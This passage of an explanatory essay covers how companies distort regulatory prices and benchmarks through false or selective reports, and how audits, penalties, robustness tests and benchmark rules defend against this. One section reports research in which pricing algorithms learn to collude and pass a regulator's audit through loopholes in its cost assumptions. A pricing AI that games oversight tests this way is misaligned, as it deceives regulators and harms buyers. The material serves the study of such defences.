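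A company needs both many customers and unusual costs to score highly. The approximation works best when each record is a small part of the data. In the example with five companies, it predicts that removing the invented company would lower the slope by 20 dollars, but the slope actually falls by 24.

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a trial of small loans in Mexico that covered about 16,500 households. The original estimate was that access to the loans lowered business profits by 4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. This was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it is not very surprising that removing one household turned it into a gain of 0.40 dollars. Removing 15 households, however, produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55.

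Collecting more data does not fix this kind of fragility. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but 1 percent of a larger sample is also more records. The fragility depends on how large the estimated effect is compared with the noise in the data. The researchers found that removing outliers did not necessarily help either, though some of the results they examined held even after 5 or 10 percent of the data was removed.

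The final rerun can prove that a result is fragile, but if the search finds nothing, a damaging group of records may still exist. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found that several shortcuts missed real fragility even in a regression with a single explanatory variable. One reason is that records can hide each other's influence. Suppose the invented company files its return twice, under two names, which raises the slope to 142 dollars. Removing one copy lowers it to 124. Doubling that effect suggests that removing both would lower it to 107, but it actually falls to 100. The only method that passed all of the researchers' tests was a simple one that removes the most influential record, refits the line and repeats.

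Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, computed how many records an auditor could remove without changing the conclusion. One of their tests used a study of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. Earlier methods had found that removing 2.8 percent of its 3,895 observations could reverse the main finding. Using their new method, they proved that removing 0.7 percent or less could not, so the smallest share that would reverse it lies between those two figures.

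Most of this work concerns the sign of an effect in academic research, but a tariff regulator needs to know amounts. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the same calculation applies to a single prediction, which could be one company's allowed revenue. The regulator would also have to remove all of a company's records together, since one company may supply hundreds.

Even then, the test understates how far a false report could move the average. Leaving out Maker C, which has a weight of 0.1 and a price of 12 dollars, lowers the average by 17 cents. If C reported 20 dollars instead, the average would rise by 80 cents. The test is most useful for choosing which records to check. Used this way, it is safer than TRIM, the defence that automatically deletes suspicious records and can delete honest ones.

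### When misreporting pays

An authority can't check everything, so audits have to discourage false reports that nobody will ever examine. If a company cares only about its expected profit, misreporting pays when

gain > probability of detection × penalty

The buyer with a weight of 0.6 gains 1.8 million dollars if it understates its price by 3 dollars on a million units. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed 18 million dollars to deter it. A buyer with a weight of 0.1 gains 300,000 dollars from the same misreport, so a penalty above 3 million dollars is enough. These penalties include repayment of the gain. Repayment alone would not deter misreporting, because a company that was caught would be no worse off than if it had reported the true price.

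The penalty should also grow with the size of the misreport. With a 10 percent chance of detection, a fixed penalty of 18 million dollars has an expected cost of 1.8 million, which just offsets the large buyer's gain from understating by 3 dollars. Understating by 4 would bring in 2.4 million at the same expected cost. If one return fixes prices for five years, the gain from understating by 3 dollars rises to 9 million, and deterring it would take a penalty above 90 million, which few regulators could impose.

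When the law limits penalties, the authority has to vary the chance of an audit instead. Suppose the maximum penalty is 6 million dollars and every audit finds any false report. Deterring the large buyer then requires an audit probability of at least 30 percent a year, while 5 percent is enough for a small buyer. With one large buyer and four small ones, these rates average one audit every two years. Auditing all five at 30 percent would average three audits every two years.

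The authority should therefore focus its audits where weight times stake is highest, which is not necessarily at the largest reporter. A buyer with a weight of 0.1 and contracts for 10 million units would gain 3 million dollars from the same misreport, more than the buyer with a weight of 0.6. The authority should still audit some low-risk returns at random. If it never audited reporters below a certain weight, a large company could split its reporting among subsidiaries to stay below that weight.

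Real audits miss false reports. If the authority audits half of all returns and an audit finds one false report in five, the chance of detection is only 10 percent. With a maximum penalty of 6 million dollars, even an audit every year would cost a dishonest buyer only 1.2 million on average, less than the large buyer's gain. More frequent audits cannot solve that problem. The authority would have to:

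- raise the maximum penalty above 9 million dollars,
- improve its audits until they find more than 30 percent of false reports, or
- cut the buyer's weight below 0.4.

Choosing better auditors may be the cheapest way to improve detection. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported far more honestly once the plants stopped choosing and paying them.

Audits can also lead to penalties for honest companies, which weakens deterrence because reporting honestly no longer rules out a penalty. Suppose the authority audits half of all returns, detects 20 percent of the false ones it audits, and wrongly penalizes 5 percent of the honest ones. Lying then raises the chance of a penalty from 2.5 to 10 percent, so the penalty needed to deter the large buyer rises from 18 to 24 million dollars. An honest company could then expect to lose 600,000 dollars a year to mistaken penalties, and would probably stop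 reporting if reporting were voluntary.

The formula leaves out damage to a company's reputation and the threat of prison, which discourage misreporting, as well as long court cases and cheap settlements, which encourage it.

### Which defences work against which distortions

An audit compares reports with facts, so it can't find a distortion in which the facts themselves serve the reporter.

| Distortion | Input audit | Comparison with independent data | Lower weight for the reporter | Other remedies |
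|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Catches it if reliable records exist | Can expose a gap | Reduces the gain | Penalties that grow with the gain |
| Real-action manipulation, such as a genuine trade made to move an index | Finds nothing wrong | May show odd timing or prices, but not the motive | Reduces the gain | Longer averaging periods |
| Selective reporting | Catches it only if the rule requires complete data | Can reveal missing deals | Reduces the gain | Compulsory reporting of every deal |
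| Lobbying over the model's variables | Does not apply | Can test the claims behind the proposal | May fail, since the lobbying can be about the weights | Publishing results under several sets of variables |

Longer averaging periods make real-action manipulation more expensive. In the VIX example, a trader spent 1 million dollars in one morning's auction and brought in 5 million. If the exchange averaged five mornings, the same million spent on one of them would have a fifth of the effect and bring in only 1 million. The drawback is that honest traders would have to spread their own trades over five days to match the settlement value.

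### Passing the audit without being honest

Companies can learn to satisfy an audit just as they learn to exploit a pricing formula. If an authority checks every figure that rises by more than 10 percent in a year, a company can avoid the checks by raising its costs by 9 percent a year. After five years, its costs will be 54 percent higher.

This can also happen with a much more careful test, such as a proposed audit for pricing software. Some regulators worry that sellers' algorithms could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) designed a statistical test that uses the prices and sales an algorithm records while it operates. The test estimates the seller's "calibrated regret", which is the extra profit the seller could have made by consistently replacing each price it charged with a different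 one. A seller that competes normally has little regret, while sellers that keep prices high together have more because each could earn more by undercutting the others.

In one of their examples, two sellers have costs of 10 and 20 cents, and buyers value each product at anything up to a dollar. Competition leads to prices of about 50 and 55 cents, while collusion could raise them to about 60 and 66. At the higher prices, the cheaper seller earns about 17.1 cents per potential customer. It could earn about 17.7 by cutting its price to 52 cents, so its regret is 0.6 cents.

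The auditor can't calculate this without knowing the seller's costs. The cheaper seller's price of 60 cents would be its best choice if its product cost about 26 cents to make, and the other seller's price of 66 cents would be its best choice at a cost of about 38 cents. An auditor who accepts any cost up to 40 cents would pass both sellers, while one who could show that neither product costs more than 25 cents would fail both. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and a second one, in which a seller ignores information that would have led it to charge less. They accept both because a regulator can't see what a seller believes.

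Sellers can benefit from the loophole without planning to. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) simulated sellers that knew their true costs and used a common trial-and-error learning method. Their algorithms settled on high prices. The audit detected this when the auditor had a narrow, accurate range for the sellers' costs, but not when the range extended far above them. The paper's remedy is to investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry. For an electricity network, much of that evidence would come from the companies' own returns, which they can manipulate.

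A slightly simpler version of the test can open another loophole. It compares the seller's profit only with what the seller would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. The 2025 paper constructs a market in which one seller steers its rival's algorithm into charging high prices. Both earn more than they would under competition, and both pass the simpler test.

An authority could instead run the software on simulated inputs before allowing its use. But the real market may look nothing like the simulation, and the 2024 paper cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that firms can hide bad behaviour from a test.

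### What disclosing variables can prevent

A company can mislead an authority with accurate data by leaving out a variable. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) studies a researcher who must report true figures but chooses which variables to disclose. Its numerical example also applies to a drug maker that wants a public insurer to pay for a treatment. Suppose the maker has data on 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of the disease and half with a severe form.

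| Patients | Recovered without treatment | Recovered with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 of 100 | 100 of 400 |
| Severe | 0 of 400 | 0 of 100 |
| All | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

The treatment halves the recovery rate among mild patients, but it appears to double the rate in the totals, only because doctors gave it mostly to mild patients, who were the only ones to recover. If the maker discloses severity, a careful insurer can work out that 25 percent of all patients would recover without treatment and 12.5 percent with it. If the maker discloses only the totals, every published figure would pass an audit, yet an insurer that assumes the worst about the missing information can still end up choosing the treatment.

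Rosenthal proves that disclosure rules out this kind of manipulation when the disclosed variables fully determine each patient's chance of receiving the treatment. In an experiment, the researchers set those chances, so they can disclose every variable that determines them. If every patient has the same chance, they can leave the other variables out. With data from ordinary practice, nobody can be sure which variables influenced the doctors, and the maker keeps some control over the result.

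Cost comparisons are usually observational. No regulator assigns companies to hilly or flat areas at random, so a company can always argue that the comparison should include another variable or drop one. Fixing the list of variables before anyone sees the results would limit this. Rosenthal cites similar guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which recommends choosing the adjustments before researchers know which patients received the drug.

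### What the rules require

The most detailed rules for protecting reported prices apply to financial benchmarks. After the Libor cases, IOSCO (2013), the international organisation of securities regulators, published 19 principles for those who run them. Several match the defences that the theory recommends:

- The administrator should consider how concentrated the market is, and how large it is compared with the contracts that depend on the benchmark.
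- The benchmark should rest on an active market with genuine transactions between independent parties.
- The administrator should publish an order of priority for its data. For benchmarks that use submissions, this normally starts with the submitter's own completed transactions and ends with expert judgement.
- The administrator should check submissions for errors before publication and look for suspicious patterns afterwards.
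- Staff who help determine the benchmark should not earn more when it rises or falls.

The administrator should also keep records for five years and appoint an independent auditor to review whether it follows its own method, which is different from checking a bank's submission against its loans. The IOSCO principles set no limit on one reporter's weight. They are not law, and IOSCO said at the time that most of its members did not regulate benchmark administrators or submitters.

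The EU turned similar ideas into law with its Benchmarks Regulation of 2016, and has since exempted many benchmarks from it. *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) explains that the old rules placed a disproportionate burden on administrators of smaller benchmarks. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the changes took effect on 8 June 2025 and apply from 1 January 2026. Most of the detailed rules now cover only critical benchmarks, two kinds of climate benchmark, and "significant" benchmarks. A benchmark is significant if financial products and contracts worth at least 50 billion euros use it. National authorities can add a smaller benchmark if it has few or no substitutes and its failure would do serious harm. An administrator can also ask for its benchmark to be covered once the products and contracts using it are worth 20 billion euros.

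Commodity benchmarks have a much lower threshold if most of their contributors are unsupervised firms. They are exempt from the rules only while the financial instruments that refer to them are worth no more than 200 million euros on average over a year. The lower threshold makes sense given the invented gas trades, since many of the companies that reported them were unsupervised.

The general threshold measures how much money depends on a benchmark, and not how easily one reporter can move it. Raising an interest-rate benchmark by 0.01 percentage points for a year shifts 4.9 million euros on contracts worth 49 billion. A bank that supplied most of the data for that benchmark would have the means and motive to distort it. The benchmark would still fall below the threshold, so a national authority would have to notice and designate it.

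Neither set of rules was written for electricity tariffs or hospital payments. The EU's AI Act may not fill this gap, but its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against data poisoning and manipulated inputs. For systems that keep learning in use, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs, a problem close to performative prediction.

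Most tariff-setting models probably fall outside Article 15. A fixed formula that people wrote is not an AI system under the Act. A trained model may be one, but it is high-risk only if its use is on the Act's list or it forms part of certain regulated products. The list includes credit scoring, decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance for individuals. It also includes safety components in electricity supply, but not the calculation of a network company's revenue cap. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

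Even for a model on the list, it is unclear how far Article 15 would help against a dishonest reporter. Its general security requirement concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", but a company that files a compulsory return is authorised to send data. The article also refers separately to data poisoning, which could cover a false return, but the wording suggests an attack on the system more than false reporting.

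American guidance also focuses mainly on attacks by outsiders. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks covers defences such as cleaning the training data and using training methods that tolerate some bad records. In May 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *AI Data Security* with American and foreign partner agencies. It advises organisations to track where their data comes from and use digital signatures to detect tampering. A signature proves that a company sent a figure and that nobody altered it on the way. DairyAmerica could have signed all its milk powder reports, and the prices would have been just as misleading. Signatures would still help an investigator by making it harder for a company to deny what it sent.

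### What protection costs

Every check takes up the reporters' time as well as the authority's. The burden falls hardest on small companies, which may need nearly as much software and legal advice as large ones to complete the same return. An authority could reduce this burden by taking each reporter's weight and stake into account. It could ask small reporters for a short return and occasional records, and require full documentation only from those that can move the price.

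Voluntary reporters can also stop reporting, as many gas traders did after the false-reporting investigations. If five equally weighted reporters become three, each one's weight rises from 20 to 33 percent, which also raises its gain from a given misreport. An authority that tightens audits of a voluntary index may therefore need the power to compel reports, or a safe harbour for honest mistakes that companies correct promptly.

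Publishing the average with and without each reporter would show outsiders who controls the price, but it would also reveal confidential figures. If the drug makers' average were 10.50 dollars with Maker C and 10.33 without it, anyone who knew that C had a weight of 0.1 could calculate C's price of 12 dollars. Rivals could use that information to coordinate their prices. The authority could instead give the detailed results to an independent reviewer and publish only a summary, such as the largest change from removing any one reporter, without naming the reporter.

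Keeping the formula secret would make it harder to exploit, and in the Kenyan experiment people responded much less accurately to rules they could not see. But a company can't challenge a mistake in a tariff if it doesn't know how the regulator calculated it. EU data protection law gives individuals, but not companies, a right to meaningful information about certain automated decisions. Companies depend instead on the general duty of public authorities to give reasons. Courts would be unlikely to accept a model's output alone as a reason for cutting a company's revenue.

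An authority can publish the formula, variables and weights while keeping secret which records it will check. A company needs the formula to understand and contest its tariff, but it can do both without knowing in advance which invoices the auditor will ask to see.
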